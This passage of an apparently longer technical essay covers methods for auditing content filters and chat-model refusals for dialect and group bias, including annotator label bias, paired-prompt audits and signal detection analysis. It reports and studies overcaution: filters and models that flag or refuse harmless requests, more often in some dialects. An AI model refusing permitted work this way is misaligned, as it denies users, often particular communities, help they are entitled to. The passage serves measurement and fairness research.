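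Canay and colleagues object that hidden factors can make even borderline cases misleading. Suppose human moderators tolerate more risk in newsworthy posts. They rate news value from 0 to 10 and flag a post if its risk is at least 30% plus 4 percentage points for each point of news value. In a northern dialect, a post's risk is 90% minus 6 percentage points for each point of news value. In a southern dialect, it is 60% minus the same amount per point. Borderline posts then have a news value of 6 and a risk of 54% in the northern dialect, and a news value of 3 and a risk of 42% in the southern one. The test would indicate a lower threshold for southern posts, although the moderators apply the same rule to both dialects.

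Canay and colleagues prove that when thresholds can vary with hidden factors, the difference between the groups' borderline outcomes can be positive, negative or zero, whether or not the decision maker is biased. If the decision maker acts as though each group has a single threshold, comparing borderline outcomes is a valid test, and the difference equals the difference between the thresholds.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as bias. If the moderators' only job was to remove harmful posts, Hull's definition would count their decisions as biased, because they also considered news value. Using one classifier with one threshold avoids such hidden factors, but errors in the scores can have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier overstates the risk of all swearing equally, and borderline southern messages contain more of it. The test would correctly show that the classifier flags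 southern messages at a lower risk on average, but the scores should be corrected for swearing, not for dialect.

### Randomly assigned reviewers

Human decision makers don't usually record which cases were borderline. Researchers can sometimes identify these cases by comparing strict and lenient decision makers who receive cases at random, as some bail judges do. Each judge then gets a similar mix of cases, so the extra people the stricter judge detains should be the borderline ones.

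The same method could work for moderators. Suppose two moderators each receive 1,000 randomly chosen posts in each dialect.

| | Northern dialect | Southern dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient moderator | 30 flags, 21 right (70%) | 100 flags, 75 right (75%) |
| Strict moderator | 50 flags, 33 right (66%) | 150 flags, 90 right (60%) |
| Extra flags by the strict moderator | 20 flags, 12 right (60%) | 50 flags, 15 right (30%) |

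Each moderator's precision differs only slightly between the dialects, and the differences are in opposite directions. The gap is much larger among the extra flags, which suggests that the moderators apply a lower threshold to southern posts. A real study would need far more posts, because two random batches never contain exactly the same mix.

The calculation also assumes that the strict moderator would flag everything the lenient one flags, and more. This assumption fails if the moderators differ in skill. If the strict moderator doesn't understand the southern dialect well, some of the extra flags will be on posts the lenient moderator would have considered obviously harmless. Hull reports that bail judges seem to vary considerably in how well they predict misconduct. Canay and colleagues add that even when the assumption holds, it only identifies the borderline cases and doesn't solve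 the problem of hidden factors that move the threshold.

Hull's ideal experiment makes one decision maker stricter or more lenient for a random set of cases. With a classifier, an auditor can do even better by running the same messages at two thresholds. The auditor doesn't need to see scores if the service has adjustable strictness, as Google's does. The auditor collects the messages that the service blocks only at the stricter setting, has people label them, and compares the share that is harmful in each dialect. But if the settings are far apart, many of these messages won't be close to either threshold, and infra-marginality can distort the comparison again.

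### LinkedIn's test of a scoring algorithm

An auditor who can see the scores can find the borderline cases directly. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) did this in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* with an older version of LinkedIn's InstaJob algorithm. InstaJob predicted how likely a member was to apply for a new job and attract a recruiter's attention, and notified the member about the job if the score was above a threshold.

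They took the lowest-scoring tenth of the cases that led to a notification and estimated

Y = α + β₁ × male + β₂ × unknown gender + γ × score + error

where Y measures whether the member applied and got a recruiter's attention. The coefficient β₁ is the difference between men and women with the same score. Men did better than women with similar scores, so the algorithm was underrating men relative to women. By the researchers' estimate, correcting this without sending more notifications would have improved the total outcome by almost 1%.

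Comparing precision could have missed the problem. In a hypothetical example from Yu and Saint-Jacques, an algorithm underrates everyone in one group by 0.2, but its precision is 90% in both groups because the other group has more outstanding candidates.

The method measures only the bias that the algorithm adds. If recruiters unfairly ignored women, an algorithm that predicted this accurately would pass the test. A moderation audit would likewise miss any bias in the people labeling the messages.

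### A borderline audit for moderation

Yu and Saint-Jacques used only cases above the threshold, because they couldn't know how members would have responded to notifications they never received. A moderation auditor can use messages from both sides, because flagging a message doesn't change whether it is harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the audit could work like this:

1. The platform provides a random sample of messages in each dialect, including those it removed, along with their scores and the threshold.
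2. The auditor selects messages that score between 0.45 and 0.55, with similar numbers from each dialect and from each side of the threshold.
3. Reviewers who know the dialect judge whether each message is harmful, without seeing its score or the platform's decision.
4. The auditor compares the share that is harmful in each dialect, using a regression like LinkedIn's to adjust for small differences in score.

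A wider range of scores includes more messages but makes the adjustment more important. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the scores are perfectly calibrated, but southern messages in that range average 0.47 and northern ones 0.53. The harmful share will then be 6 percentage points higher among northern messages, even without a double standard.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the auditor needs about 390 labeled messages per dialect. A 5-point gap requires almost 1,600. If one message in 200 falls within the range, the auditor must score about 78,000 messages in each dialect to find 390. Scoring them takes little compute, but if three people review each selected message, comparing two dialects takes more than 2,300 human judgments.

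Including messages on both sides of the threshold also helps check the data. The share of harmful messages should rise smoothly as the score passes 0.5. A sudden jump there would suggest that the reviewers knew which messages the platform had flagged, or that the platform had left some messages out.

If 50% of northern messages near the threshold are harmful but only 35% of southern ones are, the platform flags southern messages at a lower true risk. The auditor can then label higher-scoring southern messages to find the score at which half are harmful. Using that score as the southern threshold would hold both dialects to the same standard.

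Some platforms use scores to decide which messages moderators review first, so they have no single threshold to examine. The auditor would have to compare dialects across the whole range of scores, as Yu and Saint-Jacques did for a LinkedIn feature that ranks suggested contacts.

### Choosing a method by access

The best method depends mainly on what the auditor can see.

| Available data | Suitable method | Main weakness |
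|---|---|---|
| Flags only | Flag-rate test | Can't separate a lower threshold from riskier messages |
| Flags and reviews of flagged messages | Robust outcome test, plus the threshold test if there are enough groups and forums | The robust test is often inconclusive, and the threshold test depends on its model |
| Flags and reviews, with randomly assigned moderators or adjustable strictness | Marginal outcome test | Moderators may rank messages differently, and settings may be far apart |
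| Scores, the threshold and reviews | Comparison of messages just above and below the threshold | Needs many labels near the threshold |

An auditor who has only flags should start by having people review some flagged and some unflagged messages.

Reviews of both kinds also let auditors estimate each message's risk directly. Gaebler and Goel describe research that does this for people, using detailed records that are often unavailable. Moderation auditors may be better placed because they can often read the same text the classifier scored. They could train a separate model on the reviewed messages to estimate risk, then check whether the classifier flags messages with the same estimated risk equally often in each dialect.

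Outsiders can sometimes get scores without a vendor's help, because services such as OpenAI's return them for any text a customer submits. Outsiders are less likely to have a random sample of a platform's messages or to know which threshold the platform uses.

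## When labels treat dialects differently, and what paired prompts can show

Every test for a double standard except the flag-rate test relies on people to decide which messages are harmful. Shared labeling mistakes can make a biased classifier look calibrated, as in the earlier example of jokes mistaken for threats. The same mistakes can also distort the results of precision and outcome tests.

### A count with biased labels

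Suppose writers of a second dialect send exact counterparts of group A's 1,000 messages. The true risks are the same, so 90 of them are harmful. Annotators who don't speak the dialect mark all 90 as harmful, along with 27 harmless messages. Of the 60 messages with a true risk of 0.3, they mark 36 as harmful, when 18 are. Of the 30 with a true risk of 0.6, they mark 27, when 18 are.

A classifier trained on these labels learns to score messages with a true risk of 0.3 at 0.6, and messages with a true risk of 0.6 at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 100 messages in the second dialect and 40 from group A.

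| | Group A | Second dialect, by the labels | Second dialect, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 9% | 11.7% | 9% |
| Harmful share at a score of 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Harmful share at a score of 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Precision | 67.5% | 72% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

The two dialects' base rates differ only because of labeling errors. Measured against the labels, the classifier is perfectly calibrated in both dialects and its flags seem to be right more often in the second, so the robust outcome test is inconclusive. An auditor would notice the second dialect's higher false positive rate but could wrongly attribute it to infra-marginality, because that dialect appears to contain more harm. With accurate labels, the auditor would see that the classifier flags the second dialect more often and is right less often when it does.

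The annotators labeled 97% of the dialect's messages correctly, so a routine accuracy check would probably not alarm anyone. The few mistakes still mattered because they all fell on borderline messages.

Labeling errors can also make a classifier seem to apply a double standard when it doesn't. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a formula for labels that miss a fixed share γ of one group's true cases. At every score, the apparent share of true cases is then 1 − γ times the real share. If annotators missed a quarter of the harmful messages in a dialect, messages with an accurate score of 0.6 would appear to be harmful only 45% of the time, and the classifier would look too harsh on that dialect.

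Trying to make a classifier fairer using such labels can also cause harm. According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), enforcing a fairness constraint without accounting for labeling errors in one group can make the classifier less accurate for the group whose labels were correct.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that fairness researchers often admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. It recommends signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they answer yes. To apply it to annotators, an auditor needs a set of messages whose correct labels come from a better source, such as a panel of people who speak the dialect.

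### Annotators and African American English

The best-known evidence of biased labels comes from a 2019 paper by Sap, Card and colleagues. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. Crowdworkers had labeled both. A statistical model used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

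The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The other classifier wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5% of tweets in the two dialects, respectively, as abusive.

These figures alone can't separate biased labels from a real difference in content. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. The smaller collection was also very different from ordinary Twitter traffic. Its compilers had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, and 77% of the tweets they kept were labeled "offensive".

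Their experiment on annotators is stronger evidence, because the tweets stayed the same and only the instructions changed. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the researchers asked the third to consider the author's likely race.

| Tweets in African American English | Text only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
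|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, this could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes, this offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops except the one from 26.9% to 23.2% were too large to be chance. Annotators labeled the same words differently depending on what they knew about the writer. The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the rate at which annotators said a tweet could offend someone fell by 9 to 12 points, while the errors in the invented example raised the apparent base rate by only 2.7 points.

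Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would tend to flag Black writers' language and miss attacks on them.

Using narrower categories may reduce the problem. In the smaller collection, African American English was strongly correlated with "offensive" but hardly at all with "hate speech" (−0.06). Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a similar approach in criminal justice, where developers train risk tools on arrests for violent crime because arrests for drug crime seem more racially biased. A platform could likewise train and audit its classifier on narrow categories such as threats. This may not be enough,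 since African American English still had a correlation of 0.14 with "hateful" in the larger collection.

### Newer evidence on who does the labeling

An obvious response is to ask people from the community concerned. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 texts, each mentioning one of eight groups. Members of the group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the texts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in texts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for texts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognized. The groups were the people mentioned rather than speakers of a dialect, and a language model generated the texts.

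Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied dialect directly, although they measured emotion instead of harm. In their sample of 875 tweets from Los Angeles, only speakers of African American English labeled the tweets with many features of the dialect. Among tweets labeled as not angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 60% of those with many dialect features and 25% of the others. Profanity influenced the models and the outside annotators more than the speakers. Only three speakers took part, so their labels can't represent the whole community. The researchers also argue that disagreement within a community reflects real differences in how people read a text and shouldn't be treated as noise.

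Language models now do much of this labeling, and they can show the same bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 short messages, each in both Standard American English and African American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points, though 20 messages are too few to estimate its size precisely. Törnberg warns that comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels is unlikely to reveal this bias.

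### What pairing solves

Paired prompts avoid much of this difficulty. A researcher writes the same content in two dialects and runs both versions through the filter. Both versions share one label, so an annotator's mistake affects them equally. They also have the same base rate and mix of topics, so differences in content can't explain a gap, whereas they might in Ghimire's comparison of unrelated tweets. Wang and Song used identical templates for the same purpose when they compared groups by name.

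Infra-marginality requires groups with different risk distributions, so it can't create a gap between paired prompts either, as long as the rewriting left each prompt's true risk unchanged. Under that condition, a filter that flags more of the harmless prompts in one dialect is applying a double standard.

### The image-prompt audit

The fullest recent example is the August 2026 audit by Kim and colleagues. They used the 2,400 harmless prompts described earlier, which they based on photo captions, and 2,216 harmful prompts in 14 categories, including bloody scenes, drug crimes and pornography. GPT-5.4 rewrote all 4,616 prompts in each of the five other dialects, producing 23,080 paired versions.

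Three text filters checked every prompt at their default thresholds: NSFW-T, OpenAI's moderation service and LatentGuard. LatentGuard measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts and flags the prompt if the similarity exceeds 9.0131.

| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
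|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's service flagged at most 0.3% of harmless prompts in any dialect. It missed more harmful prompts in regional varieties of other languages. Its detection rate was 7.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian than in Standard German, and 2.5 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

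For African American English, LatentGuard wrongly flagged more harmless prompts but missed fewer harmful ones. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

### Checking the translations

If GPT-5.4 had made the prompts more or less harmful while rewriting them, the gaps could reflect real differences in content. To test this, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect versions back into Standard American English and compared the results with the originals. Both texts were then in the same dialect, so a scorer's dialect bias couldn't affect the comparison.

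OpenAI's service made the same decision about the original and the back-translation in 98.9% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both texts the same rating on a five-level harm scale in 94.9% of pairs, and another model rated 98.5% of pairs as having the same content. That share was lowest, at 93.2%, for harmless prompts in Chicano English, the dialect with the largest gap. In most of the remaining pairs, the model's answer changed with the order of the two texts, so they are weak evidence of a change in meaning.

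The check is good evidence that the translations describe the same scenes. It is weaker evidence about tone, because a model that translates slang back into standard English may also remove coarseness that the first translation added.

The filters might also react to any unusual text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by CLIP, an independent model of text meaning. Each of five sets of typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain its 28-point rise for Chicano English.

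Typos explain more of the other results. Typos alone, when matched to Jamaican English, lowered OpenAI's detection by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point fall in that dialect. For African American English, they accounted for 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost. Typos matched to African American English also raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, leaving 1.2 points for the dialect itself. Only NSFW-T's results on harmless prompts fit Kim and colleagues' description of the effect of typos as negligible.

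The match is also approximate. CLIP's distances may not correspond to what NSFW-T finds unusual, because NSFW-T uses a different language model.

### Default thresholds and the direction of the errors

Pairing prompts gives the dialects equal base rates but doesn't put the filters at comparable operating points. At their default settings, NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless standard prompts, LatentGuard 3.8% and OpenAI's service 0.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters fail in opposite directions. They didn't vary the text filters' thresholds, so we can only infer how much these operating points explain the contrast.

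A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's service would show only a small dialect gap on harmless prompts even if dialect shifted its scores as much as it shifted NSFW-T's. If each filter's scores for harmless prompts followed a bell curve, the shift that raised NSFW-T's flag rate from 15.6% to 43.8% would raise LatentGuard's from 3.8% to about 18%, but OpenAI's only from 0.2% to about 2%.

The average scores that Kim and colleagues report for NSFW-T and LatentGuard don't depend on a threshold. NSFW-T's average score for harmless prompts rose by 0.23 in Chicano English and 0.14 in African American English, and fell by 0.07 in Jamaican English. Its errors therefore reflect a general shift in scores, not just the 0.5 threshold.

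LatentGuard's scores suggest that the threshold shaped its results. In African American English, its average score rose more for harmless prompts (1.48) than for harmful ones (1.11). Yet the share it flagged rose by only 4 percentage points among harmless prompts, compared with 15 among harmful ones, probably because fewer harmless prompts were close to the threshold. At a lower threshold, LatentGuard might well have looked like another filter that over-flags harmless prompts in dialect.

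The threshold's position alone can't explain the result for OpenAI's service. If dialect had raised the score of every harmful prompt, the service would have caught at least as many of them at any threshold, but it caught fewer. Dialect could still have pushed scores towards the middle, lowering those of harmful prompts and raising those of harmless ones. This effect would appear mostly as missed harm at a high threshold, and also as wrongful flags at a lower one. The audit doesn't report this service's scores, but the prompts are public, so another researcher could collect the scores and compare the dialects at every threshold.

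Kim and colleagues varied one cut-off in a separate test of safeguards built into an image generator. PromptGuard adds a safety instruction to the user's prompt, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image away from harmful content during generation. The researchers counted a harmless request as over-censored if the safeguard reduced the image's similarity to the request by more than 0.1. By that measure, PromptGuard over-censored 20% of standard prompts and 50% of Chicano English prompts.

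They then tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20. PromptGuard's results were worse for all five dialects than for standard prompts at every cut-off, but the gaps shrank from 20–30 points at 0.10 to 4–8 points at 0.20. Safe Latent Diffusion's gaps stayed within 2.6 points of zero. It is therefore fairly clear that PromptGuard does worse on dialect prompts, but how much worse depends heavily on how over-censorship is defined. Because the cut-off is part of the researchers' measurement rather than a setting in any text filter, varying it can't show what NSFW-T or OpenAI's service would do at other thresholds.

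### Machine-written dialect and real speakers

No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and some of them changed more than dialect. One standard prompt describes a train at a station with its headlights and interior lights glowing. The Chicano English version describes the lights as "all glowing and stuff", and its NSFW-T score is 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard prompt. Many people who don't speak Chicano English also write "and stuff". To separate dialect from informality, a researcher would need a third version of each prompt in casual standard English.

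Machine-written dialect can also sound like a caricature. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators generally disagreed that real tweets in African American English sounded like someone mocking Black speech, but they were close to neutral when a Llama model had continued the tweets. A filter might react to this exaggeration and appear harsher than it would be with real speakers. Synthetic dialect can also understate the effects of real dialect, as it did in earlier research cited by *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

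That study has a better design. The researchers had a model translate 17,479 real tweets from African American English into standard English and back, and three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000. The researchers compared a real tweet with its standard version only if the speakers had judged the back-translation natural and the model under test gave the same answer for the back-translation as for the real tweet. This excludes many cases where the translation, rather than the dialect, changed the answer.

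Six language models labeled the sentiment of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Even among the filtered pairs, the label differed between dialects for 13% to 48% of tweets, depending on the model. Filtering removed at most 18% of the original disagreement, so translation errors explained only a small part of it. Nobody has yet published the same test for a safety filter's thresholds.

Paired prompts also can't show how many real speakers a disparity affects. Kim and colleagues chose equal numbers of prompts in every dialect and every harmless category. We would need data from real traffic to know how often people write image prompts in Chicano English and how strongly they mark the dialect when they do. The audit didn't test complete commercial image generators, whose filters may differ from the three it tested.

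### Balanced retraining

Kim and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would remove the gap. They retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on 90% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. They varied the share of dialect in the training data but kept its total size the same, and averaged the results over ten runs.

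| Training data | Average gap in false positive rates | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 0.5% dialect | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 1% dialect | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

A model trained without any dialect wrongly flagged many harmless dialect prompts, even though none of its labels were biased against dialect, so unfamiliarity alone can produce a disparity. In this test, including a very small amount of dialect in the training data was enough to fix the problem. When dialect made up only 0.5% of the data, sampling every group equally during training reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, but this improvement is uncertain because results varied so much between runs. Also using Group DRO to focus training on the worst-served group made almost no further difference.

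The near-perfect accuracy suggests that the test was easy. Harmless and harmful prompts came from different sources, and GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test data. The model may have learned to recognize those sources and GPT-5.4's version of each dialect, which would help less with borderline requests from real users.

Balanced retraining also had reliable labels, which a platform may lack, because every dialect prompt got the same label as its standard counterpart. If a platform collected real posts and had people unfamiliar with the dialect label them, training on more of those posts could teach the classifier the annotators' mistakes. The platform would need speakers of the dialect to label at least the borderline posts before retraining.

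## Refusals by language models, where no threshold is visible

A chat model answers or refuses a request without showing a score, so an auditor can't pick out borderline requests, check calibration or try another threshold. If the model refuses harmless requests on one topic more often than on another, it may refuse more readily on that topic in general, or it may be worse there at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, suggested earlier for checking annotators, can separate these explanations if the auditor has tested both harmful and harmless requests on each topic.

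### Discrimination and readiness to refuse

The theory treats the model as if it scored every request for apparent harm and refused those scoring above a hidden threshold, the criterion. Like the faster threshold test, it assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for harmful requests. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"), which measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart. The criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves is c. A negative c means that the model tends towards refusing, and a positive c means that it tends towards answering.

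Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of harmless ones. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Suppose an auditor tests a model on two topics.

| Topic | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
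|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 84% | 16% | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Immigration | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The model refuses harmless requests three times as often on immigration as on medicines, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well on both topics. Making it less ready to refuse could bring its immigration results to the same levels as medicines, with 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones refused, even if it got no better at distinguishing them. If it had refused only 84% of harmful immigration requests while still refusing 50% of harmless ones, d' would have been 1, and making it more or less ready to refuse could not have matched its results on medicines.

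The value of z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers usually adjust the counts. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses these formulas to study how well models predict their own refusals. It adds half a case to each count and one to each total.

### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. If x is a request's internal score, measured from the midpoint, the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at x is e^(d'x). With a base rate of p, the odds that the request is harmful are

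p/(1 − p) × e^(d'x)

Under the cost-based rule described earlier, refusing is worthwhile once these odds reach W/M, where W is the cost of a wrongful refusal and M is the cost of answering a harmful request. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(W/M)] / d'

The table shows the result for a model with a d' of 2.

| Base rate | Cost of answering a harmful request, relative to a wrongful refusal | Best c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
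|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9 times | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 67 times | −1 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 1% | Equal | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

A difference in c therefore does not prove a double standard. Suppose 10% of real requests about medicines and 45% of those about immigration are harmful. With a c of 0 for medicines and −1 for immigration, the model starts refusing at a 10% risk of harm on both topics. If c were 0 for both, it would still start refusing at a 10% risk on medicines, but only at 45% on immigration. The base rates must come from real traffic, not from the test set.

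### Borderline requests and unequal curves

Groups A and B from the main example show how a difference in risk distributions can look like a lower threshold for one group. The platform flags both groups' messages at a threshold of 0.5, and the scores are calibrated. But the error rates give a c of 1.36 for group A and 0.71 for group B, while the values of d' are similar (1.67 and 1.77). An auditor who saw only these values would conclude that the platform flags group B's messages much more readily.

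Adding the base rates largely corrects this. The formula for the odds then amounts to the faster threshold test, which puts the platform's threshold at a risk of 44% for group B and a similar 49% for group A.

The correction works only if the test requests resemble real ones. Suppose a test designer replaces some easy harmless requests about medicines with borderline ones, and over-refusals rise from 16% to 31%. Then d' falls to 1.5 and c to −0.25, although the model hasn't changed.

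The assumption of equal widths can also fail. Harmful requests may vary more than harmless ones, because some are blatant and others disguised. Suppose the harmful curve were 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, and their averages were two of the harmless curve's standard deviations apart. A model that refused 16% of harmless requests would then have a calculated d' of 1.67. If the same model refused more readily, so that it refused 50% of harmless requests, its calculated d' would drop to 1.33, and a change in readiness alone would look partly like a loss of discrimination.

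### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth used the theory to study what happens when an operator changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with instructions for doubtful cases, and each version had three wordings.

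Ten open-weight models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The average c was 0.30 when prompts put refusing first and 0.55 when they put answering first, and c was lower with refusing first for all 13 models. At the study's average d' of about 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and over-refusals from about 4% to 7%.

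More detailed instructions also made the models more likely to refuse. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit prompts and 0.36 with prompts that covered doubtful cases, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. d' did vary slightly with the priority set in the prompt, from 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence to 2.46 for prompts that put answering first. After accounting for the other factors, the priority explained 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of that in d'. Differences between models were much larger than either effect.

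The frontier models' scores are less reliable because each model received only 28 to 30 requests, to limit cost. The d' was 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. With the usual adjustment, a perfect record on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests gives a d' of 3.6, while one on 600 and 250 gives 6.0. The frontier models' scores therefore aren't comparable with those of the open-weight models, which ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the prompts still affected c more than d'.

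The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. About a third of all responses in the wider study were clarifying questions, roughly twice the share that were refusals, and the analysis counted these questions as non-refusals. A prompt that led a model to question suspicious users instead of refusing them would therefore raise c, even if the model did not give harmful help more often.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's findings affect how to read studies that compare dialects or groups, though their own study didn't make such comparisons. An audit with one system prompt measures one operating point, much like an audit of a filter at its default threshold. A business that builds on the same model with a stricter prompt may see a different disparity.

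A new version of a model can change c or d'. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured whether AI agents hold back from tasks they shouldn't carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d' barely changed. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, c rose from 0.13 to 0.47 and d' from 1.37 to 1.78, so the newer model was more inclined to act but better at distinguishing tasks it should carry out from tasks it shouldn't.

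### Tracing a curve without scores

An auditor can use system prompts as a rough substitute for a threshold. Each prompt, from permissive to strict, gives one pair of refusal rates, and the pairs trace part of an ROC curve. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) also tests the theory's assumption that the two curves have equal width. If they do, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1. In the example with the wider harmful curve, the slope would be 0.67.

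The rise in over-refusals from 4% to 7% suggests that ordinary prompts may cover only a short stretch of the curve. A prompt can also change d', which moves the model to a different curve. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated each ROC curve from a model's average d' instead of measuring it over a range of thresholds, so their curves don't show whether the widths are equal.

Another option is repeated sampling, where an auditor could send each request 20 times and use the number of refusals as a score. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. A request refused 6 times would count as refused at a cut-off of 5 but not at 10, and varying the cut-off would trace a curve for each group.

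Repeating a request helps only if the responses vary. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt five times in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* and found that once Llama 3.1 8B had refused a prompt, it was more likely to refuse that prompt again. If most requests get either 0 or 20 refusals in 20 runs, the extra runs add little information. The share of refusals also measures how consistently a model refuses a request, which may differ from the model's estimate of the risk.

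### Tests with only harmful requests

Most studies of how refusals vary by group have tested only one kind of request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) used 800 templates of requests for hateful or demeaning text, such as an essay on why a group shouldn't have important jobs at technology firms. Khorramrouz and Levy filled in the templates with 41 groups and sent the requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024.

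On average across the models, requests targeting Mexicans, transgender people, Jews and Muslims were refused most often. Requests targeting Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists were refused least often. GPT-4o showed no clear difference by gender.

The templates were identical across groups, which is good evidence that the group's name affected the response. But the study included no harmless requests, so it measures H but not FA. Suppose a model refuses 84% of abusive requests about Canadians and 97.7% of those about Mexicans, and also refuses 16% of harmless requests about Canadians. If it refuses 16% of harmless requests about Mexicans too, it is better at telling abusive requests from harmless ones when they are about Mexicans, with a d' of 3 instead of 2. If it refuses 50%, d' is 2 for both groups, and the model is just more likely to refuse any request about Mexicans,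 abusive or harmless. Mexicans get more protection from abuse in both cases, but in the second, users also have half of their harmless requests about Mexicans refused. Adding harmless templates, such as a request for an essay on a group's contributions to technology, would distinguish these cases.

Khorramrouz and Levy also recorded partial refusals, in which the model wrote the abusive text but added a disclaimer or ethical warning. Counting these as refusals would raise H even though the user got the text.

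### Tests with only harmless requests

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as one about criticism of anarchism. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others stated no identity and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the everyday spoken English of Singapore.

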